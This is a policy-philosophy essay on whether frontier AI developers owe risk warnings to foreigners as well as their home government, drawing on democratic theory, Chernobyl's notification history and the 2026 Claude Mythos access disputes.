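A cyberattack could change the split much more. Suppose a model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack on a regional power grid that would kill 100,000 people, which is 100 expected deaths. If the grid is in Texas, all 100 are in the United States, and the nurse has little to complain about. If it is in East Africa, none are, and a US government that counted only people at home would spend nothing to prevent the attack.

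This matters because shared danger is probably the best practical reason for the nurse to rely on Washington. A president who wants to protect Ohio from an epidemic will make the company secure its model, which also protects Nairobi, even if the president never thinks about Kenya. But this reason doesn't apply to the $20 billion safeguard, to an attack on a distant power grid, or to measures that mainly help people abroad, such as warning Kenyan hospitals.

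### What the all-affected principle implies for disclosure

Under the all-affected principle, everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. The idea goes back to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl revived it in 1970 as a rule about who should take part in a government. He recalled a friend in Latin America suggesting, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

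Dahl was writing about governments, but in *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) introduce a volume in which most contributors extend the principle to other bodies, including private companies. Their opening example, from a novel by Neal Stephenson, is a billionaire in Texas who fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Fung and Gray ask whether the countries that lose should have a say even if Americans, as winners, support him. The company in the pathogen case is in much the same position, except that other countries could at least detect the sulphur.

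People can't take part in a decision they don't know about. So if the nurse is entitled to a say in whether the company runs its model, she is normally entitled to hear about the model first. This holds even for influence much weaker than a vote. Fung and Gray mention speaking at a public meeting, joining a protest and writing an opinion piece, and the nurse would need to know about the model to do any of these. They also mention a passive form of influence, in which the law makes decision-makers review the effects on outsiders, but a company could do that in secret. The all-affected principle therefore supports disclosure unless its defender is content with passive influence.

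Archon Fung had made a more direct case for disclosure in *Infotopia* (2013). He argued that information about large organisations should be "rich, deep, and readily available", in proportion to how far they jeopardise citizens' interests, and that people should be able to understand it and act on it. By this standard, a frontier developer owes the public far more information than a biscuit manufacturer does. Fung wrote about citizens, but a company can jeopardise the nurse's interests as badly as those of a voter in its own country.

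### What the all-subjected principle implies for disclosure

Under the all-subjected principle, only people bound by a decision's rules are owed a say in it. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges used this reasoning to argue that if the state could send women to the scaffold, women should be able to enter the legislature. The voter in Ohio has to obey American law, and the police can arrest her if she doesn't. The company's decision to run its model doesn't require the nurse to do anything, so the principle gives her no say in it.

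The principle supports some disclosure, but this mostly helps the voter. People can't obey or challenge rules they can't read, so anyone who accepts the principle has reason to want laws published. The voter could object to a secret agreement between her government and AI companies, for example, because it is part of how her state governs her.

The nurse could claim a right to know about American rules that bind her. As Goodin points out in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), a set of essays from the same volume by five political theorists, states increasingly apply their laws to foreigners abroad. They have long done so for piracy and counterfeiting their currency, and now often do so for terrorism. A Kenyan who hacked into an American developer's computers could be prosecuted in the United States, so the principle arguably gives Kenyans a say in that law, but not a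 claim to a warning about a pathogen.

In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), the political theorist Mark Warren objected that the all-subjected principle is tidy but loses relevance as a result. It leaves out dangers that cross borders without anyone giving an order, and an epidemic could restrict the nurse's life more than any foreign law. A defender can reply that being harmed differs from being ruled, and that a vote is the remedy for being ruled.

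That seems a good reply about voting, but it doesn't justify silence. The nurse could be owed a warning without being owed any say in American decisions, just as the quarry's neighbours hear a siren but can't forbid the blast.

### Whether a right to be told escapes the objections

Critics of the all-affected principle have mostly had voting in mind. A right to be told about a risk is weaker than a right to decide on it, so it might avoid their objections.

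One objection is that almost every decision affects everyone. Goodin largely accepted this in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). As Lagerspetz explains the reasoning in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), anyone who spends a dollar on one thing could have spent it on another, so everyone in the world has a possible stake in how it is spent. Goodin concluded that in principle people should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", though he admitted that this might be wildly impractical. If everyone in the world had an equal vote on US laws, people in the United States would cast about 4 per cent of the votes.

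A right to be told about everything would also be absurd, since nobody could read it all. The right needs a threshold, which could be based on Warren's essay. He argued that people's claims grow stronger the more their essential interests are affected, such as food, shelter and security, and that failing to get into a new film doesn't count. A serious risk of death clearly does. The threshold can also be lower for warnings than for votes, because each new voter weakens everyone else's vote, whereas a warning stays just as useful when more people read it.

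Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the all-affected principle. Four men propose to the same woman, and her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Anna Stilz adds that Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016. Under the principle, they could presumably have voted to admit themselves, because they outnumbered Harvard's students and academic staff.

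These examples also suggest a limit to the right to be told. The woman doesn't have to tell her suitors why she refused them, because whom she marries is her own business. A company might say the same about its research, but running a model that could help start an epidemic is much harder to describe as the company's own business. Stilz thinks that duties of justice limit what people and organisations may decide alone, and she accepts that decision-makers shouldn't impose significant harms on outsiders.

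Another objection is that nobody knows who is affected until someone has made the decision. Suppose a council must choose whether to build a road through Anne's farm or Ben's. The choice will affect only one of them, so the council can't use the effects to decide who votes. Lagerspetz thinks it is natural to include both because either might be affected, but this leads back to Goodin's worldwide vote.

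This is less of a problem for warnings, because people are exposed to a risk before anyone knows whom it will harm. The company can't tell who would die in an epidemic, but it knows the pathogen could spread almost anywhere. If a model can attack power grids, the company may not know which countries are in danger and may warn too many people.

Including unaffected people is a much less serious mistake with warnings than with votes. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, in which a million unaffected people also vote. The million could easily decide the outcome, and the thousand would lose control of their own affairs. If the million instead received the same warning as the thousand, some might worry needlessly, but the thousand would lose nothing.

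The most serious objection is that giving foreigners a say overrides domestic self-government. Stilz imagines the Navajo Nation deciding whether its elementary schools should teach in English or Navajo. The choice affects textbook salesmen and English teachers elsewhere, but she thinks it belongs to the Navajo alone.

She also doubts that a vote would always protect outsiders. In her example, factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia, and the two countries vote together on what to do. If nearly all 30 million Peruvians want to protect jobs, they will outvote the 10 million Bolivians, who might do better with an international regulator. With AI the numbers are reversed, because foreigners outnumber people in the United States by more than twenty to one. They could vote to shut down every American developer, or to force one to release a model that Americans considered too dangerous.

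Telling the nurse about the model leaves the decision with Americans, so a right to be told avoids most of this objection. But if Congress held an open debate and voted to stop companies from warning foreigners, that right would conflict with a democratic decision.

Ben Saunders, in *Defining the demos* (2012), suggests how to resolve the conflict. He argued against giving everyone affected a vote, and preferred to limit what a people may do to outsiders, much as each person's freedom does not extend to injuring others. States already accept such limits when they agree not to poison rivers that flow into other countries. A duty to warn would be a fairly modest limit, since Congress could still let the company run the model.

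Lagerspetz also argues for something weaker than a vote. He rejects the all-affected principle for deciding who votes, but he thinks people significantly affected by an organisation's decision usually have "a *prima facie* right to be heard", which holds unless there are stronger reasons against it. This may include a right to be informed and consulted. He was thinking mainly of people such as employees and customers, so he might not extend the right to the nurse. But he bases it on the fact that a decision affects someone's life, which applies to her as much as to the company's staff. He adds that the American government's decisions may affect him more than those of his own government in Finland. He thinks this gives him no right to take part in American politics, but may oblige the United States to take his interests into account.

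The nurse's claim is harder to base on democracy if it is only a right to be told. Stilz points out that a benevolent monarch could listen to his subjects without giving them any power, so even a right to be heard isn't obviously a democratic right. The nurse's right to be told avoids most of the objections because it doesn't give her a share in the decision. But then the right is based on the danger she faces, which the voter in Ohio faces too, and not on her lack of a vote.

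### If Washington already counts foreign lives

A defender of telling only the home government can go further and say the nurse doesn't need a vote. Votes are useful because they make officials take people's interests seriously, and officials might do that anyway. Stilz distinguishes between giving outsiders' interests fair weight and giving outsiders influence over the decision, and she thinks influence is sometimes a poor way to secure fair weight. If American officials counted all 8,000 expected deaths and bought the $20 billion safeguard, it is not obvious what complaint the nurse would still have.

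The philosopher Philip Pettit's work suggests an answer. He argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Melissa Williams traces the idea to Roman law, which distinguished slaves, who lived at a master's will, from free citizens, whom the law protected.

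Sean Gray applies the idea across borders in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*. He imagines that the United States plans a law allowing heavy pollution to flow into Canada, then drops it. The plan has harmed no Canadians, but the United States could revive it whenever it liked. Gray thinks this is already wrong, because Canadians depend on a power they can't control. The nurse likewise depends on American officials continuing to care about people like her.

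Officials' concern for foreigners can change after an election in which those foreigners, such as people in Kenya, had no vote. When President Obama's officials estimated the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide, they counted harm worldwide and arrived at roughly $50. In 2017 President Trump's officials counted only harm to the United States and gave less weight to the future, which cut the figure to $7 or less. President Biden's administration went back to counting worldwide harm in 2021, and in 2025 Trump's second administration told agencies to stop using the figure in most decisions.

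People who sincerely want to help can also do harm when those they mean to help have no say. Fung and Gray describe the Gates Foundation's work on AIDS in Botswana, which cost about $100 million. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality grew and deaths in childbirth rose sharply. Some critics think the foundation's higher pay drew doctors and other health workers away from ordinary care. People in Botswana had little opportunity to influence the foundation's decisions.

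If Pettit and Gray are right, the nurse suffers a distinct wrong that the voter suffers much less, if at all. That wrong is mainly domination, because she depends on what the company and the American government choose to do, and she still would if the company published everything it knew. Silence makes her position worse because she can't object to a risk she has never heard of, so a warning is part of the remedy.

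The rest of the remedy doesn't have to be a vote. Pettit emphasizes people's ability to contest what the powerful do, and Gray says that freeing people from domination doesn't always require full voting rights. The nurse would depend less on developers' goodwill if a law required them to warn people abroad and a court would hear a foreigner's complaint when they didn't. A company's voluntary promise would help her much less, because the company can withdraw it.

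Critics of Pettit complain that, on his definition, domination is everywhere and perhaps nobody is free, because a large enough group of anyone's neighbours could get together and overpower them. His defenders can answer that a crowd would first have to organise itself, and that the law would usually stop it. But the company is already organised and could decide at any time to run a more dangerous model, and no law gives the nurse a way to stop it. The objection may succeed against Pettit's general theory, but it is weaker in this case.

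Gray also describes a complaint that the voter has and the nurse lacks. He calls it usurpation, which means making decisions in people's name without involving them. When American officials deal with the company's warning in secret, they act for the voter in Ohio, who might have wanted them to do something else, but they don't claim to act for the nurse. So the voter's right to remove her government partly excuses the company for not telling her, but secrecy also gives her a complaint against that government.

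### When people have no vote at home either

The nurse in Nairobi can at least vote in Kenya, and Kenyan politicians can take up her case with Washington. A nurse in Asmara, Eritrea, has no such help, because her country has held no national election since independence in 1993. If Washington briefed the Eritrean government about the danger and it ignored the warning, she couldn't remove it.

On Stilz's view, a government can represent its people without elections. She thinks a constitutional monarchy, for example, can be legitimate if it protects basic rights, its people freely share a commitment to being governed that way, and they have some means of changing it. This view is reasonable, but it gives little support to the claim that Eritrea's government represents its people, since that government has held journalists and critics for years without trial.

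Terry Macdonald, another contributor to the volume, considers people who live near mines and similar projects run by multinational companies. Their governments are often more beholden to the companies than to them. Fung and Gray summarise her as arguing that such people are entitled to bypass their governments and take part directly in regulating the companies. The same reasoning suggests that the developer should publish a warning that the nurse in Asmara can read, instead of relying on a confidential briefing to her government.

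She could do less with a warning than a nurse in Nairobi could, because she can't safely campaign for better preparations and the government might punish her for passing the news on. But she may need the warning more, since nobody in power has to act on her behalf. With a public warning, she could at least learn which symptoms to take seriously and isolate patients sooner if an epidemic began.

If a Chinese developer tells only China's national government about a catastrophic risk, neither a family in Hangzhou nor a family in Ohio can vote out the people dealing with it. It is much more plausible that the company wrongs both families than that it wrongs neither. Yet it would wrong neither if silence were wrong only because it left foreigners worse protected than local voters, since the family in Hangzhou can't vote the government out either.

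## Whether home governments pass warnings on

If a developer tells only its home government, people abroad depend on that government to pass the warning on. Goodin's argument excuses the company only if it does, just as a bather may stay on the beach only if the lifeguard actually goes in. Two cases give some evidence of what governments do: the Soviet Union's handling of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and the 2026 release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system.

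### The first three days after Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The plant's managers told Moscow that the reactor was intact and that radiation was modest, partly because their instruments could not measure higher levels. A government commission arrived that evening and found otherwise. On the afternoon of 27 April, buses took almost 50,000 people out of Pripyat, the town next to the plant. By then the Soviet government knew the accident was serious, but it had told no other country.

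The wind carried the radioactive cloud towards Scandinavia. Finnish instruments detected it on 27 April, but a strike by civil servants delayed any announcement. On the morning of 28 April, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Managers suspected a leak in their own plant and evacuated it. Then other Swedish stations also detected raised radiation, and scientists worked out from the wind that the source was in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, the main Soviet television news carried a statement of a few sentences saying that an accident had happened at Chernobyl, one reactor was damaged, and the government had set up a commission.

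The delay mattered for people's health. Reactor accidents release radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer there, especially in children. Ordinary iodine blocks it, but works best when taken before exposure or within a few hours. Poland was a Soviet ally, yet it learned of the cloud from its own monitoring stations on 28 April. It began handing out iodine the next day and treated about ten million children. With a warning from Moscow, it could have started sooner.

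The Soviet government treated its own people no better after the Chernobyl accident. The May Day parade in Kyiv went ahead, and children in Belarus, Ukraine and western Russia kept drinking contaminated milk. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children or teenagers, and the accident probably caused a large share of them.

An elected government would probably pass warnings on more reliably than a secretive dictatorship like the Soviet Union, but it might still withhold some. Within days of a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Britain banned the sale of milk from nearby farms. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report on the fire secret because he feared it would put the United States off sharing nuclear technology. American officials could be similarly tempted to withhold an embarrassing finding about American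 AI, particularly while they are trying to sell that AI abroad.

The Soviet silence also lasted less than three days because fallout sets off alarms in other countries, whereas a test result on an AI company's server does not. If the US government withheld the finding in the pathogen case, nobody in Sweden or Kenya would detect it, and the silence could last for years.

### What the 1986 convention requires

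When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, no general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. Governments drafted one in Vienna that summer, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It opened for signature on 26 September and came into force a month later.

The convention applies when an accident at a reactor, fuel plant, waste store or similar facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The facility can belong to a private company. The country responsible must then do two things:

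1. It must notify the countries that are or may be physically affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "forthwith". It can reach the other countries directly or through the agency. This first notice gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place.
2. It must promptly send whatever information it has that would help those countries limit the harm. This includes the likely cause, how much material has escaped, the weather, radiation measurements, and what it is doing to protect people nearby.

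The IAEA passes the notice to its members and to any other country that may be affected, whether or not that country has joined the convention. Each party names a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

A treaty like this would solve a practical problem with warnings about AI. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the United States would have to notify nearly two hundred governments of a finding about pathogens. With the nuclear model, it could notify one agency, which would then inform the other governments.

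The convention requires countries to give notice "forthwith", but it sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to do so. The country that had the accident decides for itself whether the release could matter to other countries. Countries may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Notice goes to governments, and the convention does not require them to tell their people anything.

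For AI, the convention's most important gap is that the duty begins only once an accident has happened. In 1983, while starting up a Chernobyl-type reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, Soviet engineers found that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it. This flaw contributed to the Chernobyl explosion three years later. Even if the convention had existed in 1983, it would not have obliged the Soviet Union to tell Sweden about the flaw. The finding in the pathogen case is much more like the Ignalina finding than the explosion, so an AI treaty copied from the nuclear one would leave the family in Nairobi uninformed until something had gone wrong.

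### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from nuclear fuel. No country had reported an accident, and none reported a cause when the IAEA asked. France's radiation safety institute used weather data to trace the cloud to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's state nuclear company denied any accident at its plants, although the Russian weather service had measured high levels near Mayak, a nuclear fuel reprocessing complex in the southern Urals. In 2019 a team of about seventy scientists, led by Olivier Masson, also pointed to Mayak as the likely source, but Russia has not accepted this.

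The ruthenium levels in Europe were too low to hurt anyone. Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, Russia could therefore argue that it had no duty to notify, because the release was never significant for another country's safety. A government that wants to stay silent can usually make a similar argument, and a treaty on AI would need terms as open to interpretation as "significance".

Not every government uses the discretion the convention allows. In March 2011, Japan was reporting to the IAEA on the Fukushima plant within hours of the earthquake that disabled it. But people around the world had seen the tsunami on television, so Japan could hardly have hidden the accident. A danger that only the home government knows about would be a harder test, and neither Japan's case nor Russia's in 2017 quite fits that description.

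### What Anthropic told everyone about Claude Mythos

Anthropic issued the first warning about Mythos itself rather than leaving it to its government. On 7 April 2026 it published *Project Glasswing*, which announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security. The company also published a 244-page system card, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

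Anthropic held back the operational detail. It reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and described some that they had already repaired. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that can later prove the company had a particular document without revealing its contents.

Anthropic also held back the model because it expected that others would soon build models with the same abilities, perhaps without safeguards, and it wanted defenders to find and repair flaws first. It gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty others that build or maintain critical software. It would not release the model generally until safeguards could block the model's most dangerous answers.

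The developer released the general risk information publicly, so people in other countries could read it on the same day as Americans. The Mythos case therefore cannot show whether the US government would have passed on a warning that it alone held. Most of the complaints from abroad were about briefings and model access.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it gave or took from people outside the United States |
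|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | General risk information, for everyone |
| 13 April | Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its test results | General risk information, for everyone |
| 18 May | News breaks of a planned Anthropic briefing for the Financial Stability Board | A briefing, for leading central banks and finance ministries |
| Late May to early June | Anthropic offers access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | A promise of model access |
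| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Loss of model access |
| 22 June | Five Eyes agencies publish a joint warning | General risk information, for everyone |
| 26 June | The US government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 | Nothing |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the restrictions | Model access becomes possible again |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | Model access, for one EU agency |

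### Who got a briefing in April

According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic said that before it announced the project, it had briefed senior American officials on what Mythos could do in attack and defence. Those briefed included officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. Digital Watch reports that the company also briefed the British government.

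Britain also got access to Mythos. According to Tech Policy Press, its AI Security Institute tested the model and published the results within six days of the announcement, and the government sent business leaders an open letter about the danger two days later. The institute thought Mythos was a significant advance on earlier models but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

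Officials in continental Europe knew much less. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about their contact with Anthropic, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Those talks had given the BSI some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party* read the same reporting as suggesting that some of the other agencies had seen some form of limited preview, so the gap may have been a little narrower than that count implies.

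The Dutch agency told Politico that the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details". This complaint is fair, but it concerns operational detail. The Dutch knew that a danger existed, what kind it was and roughly how serious Anthropic believed it to be, but they couldn't check the claim or find out which Dutch systems were exposed.

They could still get some of the benefit through software updates, but these are slow to arrive. In its later post on expanding the project, Anthropic called verifying, disclosing and patching flaws the bottleneck, because Mythos-class models find so many of them. A hospital running software that nobody maintains any more gets no updates for it.

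### How central banks and finance ministries found out

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reports that the Bank of Canada met the country's main banks to discuss Mythos on the Friday three days after the announcement. Many finance officials were alarmed by press reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called in the heads of Wall Street's biggest firms to warn them about the model.

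Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at Columbia University the following week that he had woken up, on what he thought was the previous Friday, to the news that Anthropic might be able to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He was joking at his own expense and may have heard something earlier. But if he meant it literally, he learned of the danger from the news even though Anthropic had briefed his government and a British institute was testing the model. Warnings can fail to be passed on within a government as well as between governments.

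That week, finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) describes them seeking information. It was unclear how much Anthropic was sharing with officials or banks outside the United States, and an American who ran a European bank had been promised a briefing. Several European officials planned to encourage their American counterparts at the meetings to share what they could, which suggests that the Treasury had not already told them what it told Wall Street.

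Of the events in April, the Treasury's meeting most resembles the opening case. A home government that believed a danger was serious warned domestic companies in private, and officials abroad heard about it from journalists. But the meeting also gives some reason to rely on governments. Anthropic's announcement had been on its website for days, yet foreign officials seem to have become much more worried once they knew that the US Treasury was taking it seriously.

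The Financial Stability Board is the obvious body to spread a warning among central banks. It coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies and is chaired by Bailey, a British official. According to The Star, the board had mostly kept out of cybersecurity because some members were reluctant to be open in a group that includes countries such as China. That left the subject to smaller groups such as the G7. Palyekar and Parashuraman reported for Reuters, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic agreed in May, at Bailey's request, to brief leading finance ministries and central banks from the board. Foreign officials therefore got the warning directly from an American company.

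### Whether American and British officials passed anything on

There is little public evidence that the US government formally notified other governments about Mythos. heise online's *Anthropic*, a German news report, says European security authorities could learn about the model only from the media and, at best, from conversations with US colleagues. Some information was therefore probably shared informally. Intelligence agencies rarely announce what they tell their allies, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that they told them nothing.

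Britain almost certainly received more than others. Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes a close partnership between the British institute and the US government, built on Britain's membership in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Someone she quotes could even imagine the institute warning China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. Nobody seems to have tried this.

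The British government passed its findings on by publishing them. Two weeks later Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, and that Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). But Britain isn't Anthropic's home government. It had findings to publish because Anthropic had let Britain's institute test the model. If Anthropic had told only Washington, it would have met its duty under the division-of-labour view, but the fullest government assessment available to Kenyans in April might not have existed.

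American officials from CISA and the National Security Agency eventually signed a public warning with the other Five Eyes cyber security agencies. An Australian notice, ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), dates the warning 22 June. The agencies told business leaders everywhere that advanced AI would soon transform hacking: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They advised organisations to repair flaws faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical ones, and practise for a break-in. CyberScoop noted that the statement cites no classified sources.

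This is general risk information that a home government can share worldwide without helping an attacker, and a hospital in Nairobi could act on it, which counts in favour of the first view. But it came eleven weeks after Anthropic's own announcement, did not name a model, and added little to what the company had already said about the danger.

### Whether smaller models could find the same flaws

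How much anyone lost by not being briefed depends partly on whether Mythos was as unusual as Anthropic claimed. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of Anthropic's main examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports this and quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the launch "very much a PR play" and added that the people panicking about its implications were right.

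Fort's result is good evidence that other models could recognise such flaws, but weaker evidence that smaller models could have replaced Mythos. Others could repeat the FreeBSD example only after Anthropic had published it, and recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Anthropic also claimed that Mythos had built a working attack on FreeBSD without human help, which is harder than noticing the flaw.

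If cheaper models can do some of the same work as Mythos, keeping the general danger secret protects people less, because attackers have other tools. People abroad also have more reason to want the warning, since restricting access to Mythos doesn't remove the threat to them.

### The directive of 12 June

By June the dispute was about access to two newer Anthropic models. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, and was available to a limited group of defenders. On 12 June Anthropic received a US export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It switched both off for all customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend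 access to Fable 5* (2026).

An administration official gave the government's reasons in Axios' *Scoop*. Another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had found a way around the safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when it did not. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

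Anthropic thought this was a misunderstanding. It understood the government's concern to be about Fable 5 and said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but *The Anthropic episode*, by the legal scholar Théodore Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, for much the same reason.

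The directive cut off access, but as Anthropic described it, nothing in the order stopped the company from talking about the danger. Anthropic published its account the same day. The recall is still probably the best test in the episode of whether Washington warns others. American officials forced it because they believed that a product in use around the world could help hackers. Christakis, who is otherwise fairly sympathetic to the officials, faults them for neither consulting nor notifying allies. Officials could answer that removing the product removed the danger. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things and stayed on sale, either the ability was not very dangerous or foreign governments still needed to hear about it.

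Christakis argues that the order was not an attack on Europeans, though many of them took it as one. The government had first asked for a pause that would have applied to Americans as well, and export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Export control law applies by nationality, so the order did too. This made it a weak security measure, because it stopped a French defender protecting a hospital but, under its terms, would not have stopped an American criminal.

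His explanation fits the order itself better than the events around it. Some early users kept access to Mythos Preview throughout, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos. ENISA, which Anthropic had only just invited to join, learned that it would get no access (The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). When the government relaxed the order on 26 June, it allowed Mythos 5 only to a select group of companies and agencies, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Officials were protecting American networks first, as American voters would expect. That required no hostility to Europe, but it makes them unreliable guardians of people in other countries.

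They had shown the same priorities in April, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. It was concerned about the risk of misuse and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the service for federal agencies.

### The G7 and "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the directive was issued. Representatives of several countries and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. Diplomats quoted in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the partners might be countries or companies. Before the directive, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than fifteen countries, including some that run hospitals, power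 grids and water supplies.

*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that by the end of the summit the leaders had promised closer coordination on AI. They had also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The partners scheme was still under discussion.

A scheme like this would be a poor way to decide which countries get warnings, even if it could be a sensible way to decide which ones get a tool that can break into computers. A country with security too weak to hold the model can be among the most exposed to it for the same reason. If the US government came to treat warnings as another benefit of partnership, countries outside the scheme would miss them, even though they are very easy to share.

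Even close partners could not count on access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed access. Washington was not responsible for all of the delay, because Anthropic and the EU spent much of that time negotiating terms. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. According to a person familiar with the matter, the British institute did not get it either, so it could not publish an independent account of that version, although it had published one of the first Mythos within a week.

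## Who can receive a warning where there is no safety institute

Britain could test the first Mythos within a week because it had an AI safety institute with the staff to do it. Most countries have no such institute, so a developer that wanted to warn their governments would first have to work out whom to contact.

### How many countries have an institute

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety institutes, and the count depends on what qualifies as one. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists ten countries that have one: the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. It also includes the European Union, whose AI Office does some of the same work.

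Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create a safety institute and formally announced it on 31 August (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). For now the institute draws on two existing agencies and has no permanent legal form. Malaysia announced one in July, according to the news site Lowyat.NET (*Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*). China has a network of organisations that does similar work. *From Safety to Innovation*, published by Tech Policy Press, counts this network as part of a "second wave" of institutes.

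If all thirteen countries count, 180 of the UN's 193 members have no institute of their own. The EU's AI Office covers 25 of those, leaving 155 with neither. Because India and China are among the thirteen, the 155 countries contain only about half of the world's people. Some of the 155 are well off, as are some countries that rely on the AI Office. In November 2026, for example, the Dutch government was still considering whether to set up an institute, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026).

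The international network of safety institutes, called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025, has ten members. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists them as the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Even if every EU country is counted as represented, 158 UN members are outside the network.

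The network mainly works out how to test models, but institutes that know each other can also share what they learn. In July 2026, the Canadian and South Korean institutes agreed to exchange information on AI risks and evaluations and to consult regularly (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). A country without an institute has no obvious body to sign such an agreement.

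Kenya's membership in the network helps the family in Nairobi because it gives a developer at least one Kenyan office to contact. It may not do much more than that, because Kenya joined before announcing any details of an institute. Uganda's government is not a member, so a family in Kampala is a better test of what happens when a developer has nobody to contact.

Having a safety institute doesn't guarantee that a warning leads to action. Wählisch points out that Britain's institute can find a dangerous ability in a model but can't make the company delay the release or strengthen its safeguards. The institute also depends on companies for access, so it has a reason not to criticise them harshly. He also lists questions Germany has yet to settle, including which authority could order a company to act and when the public should hear about a threat.

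### Whether a missing recipient changes the duty

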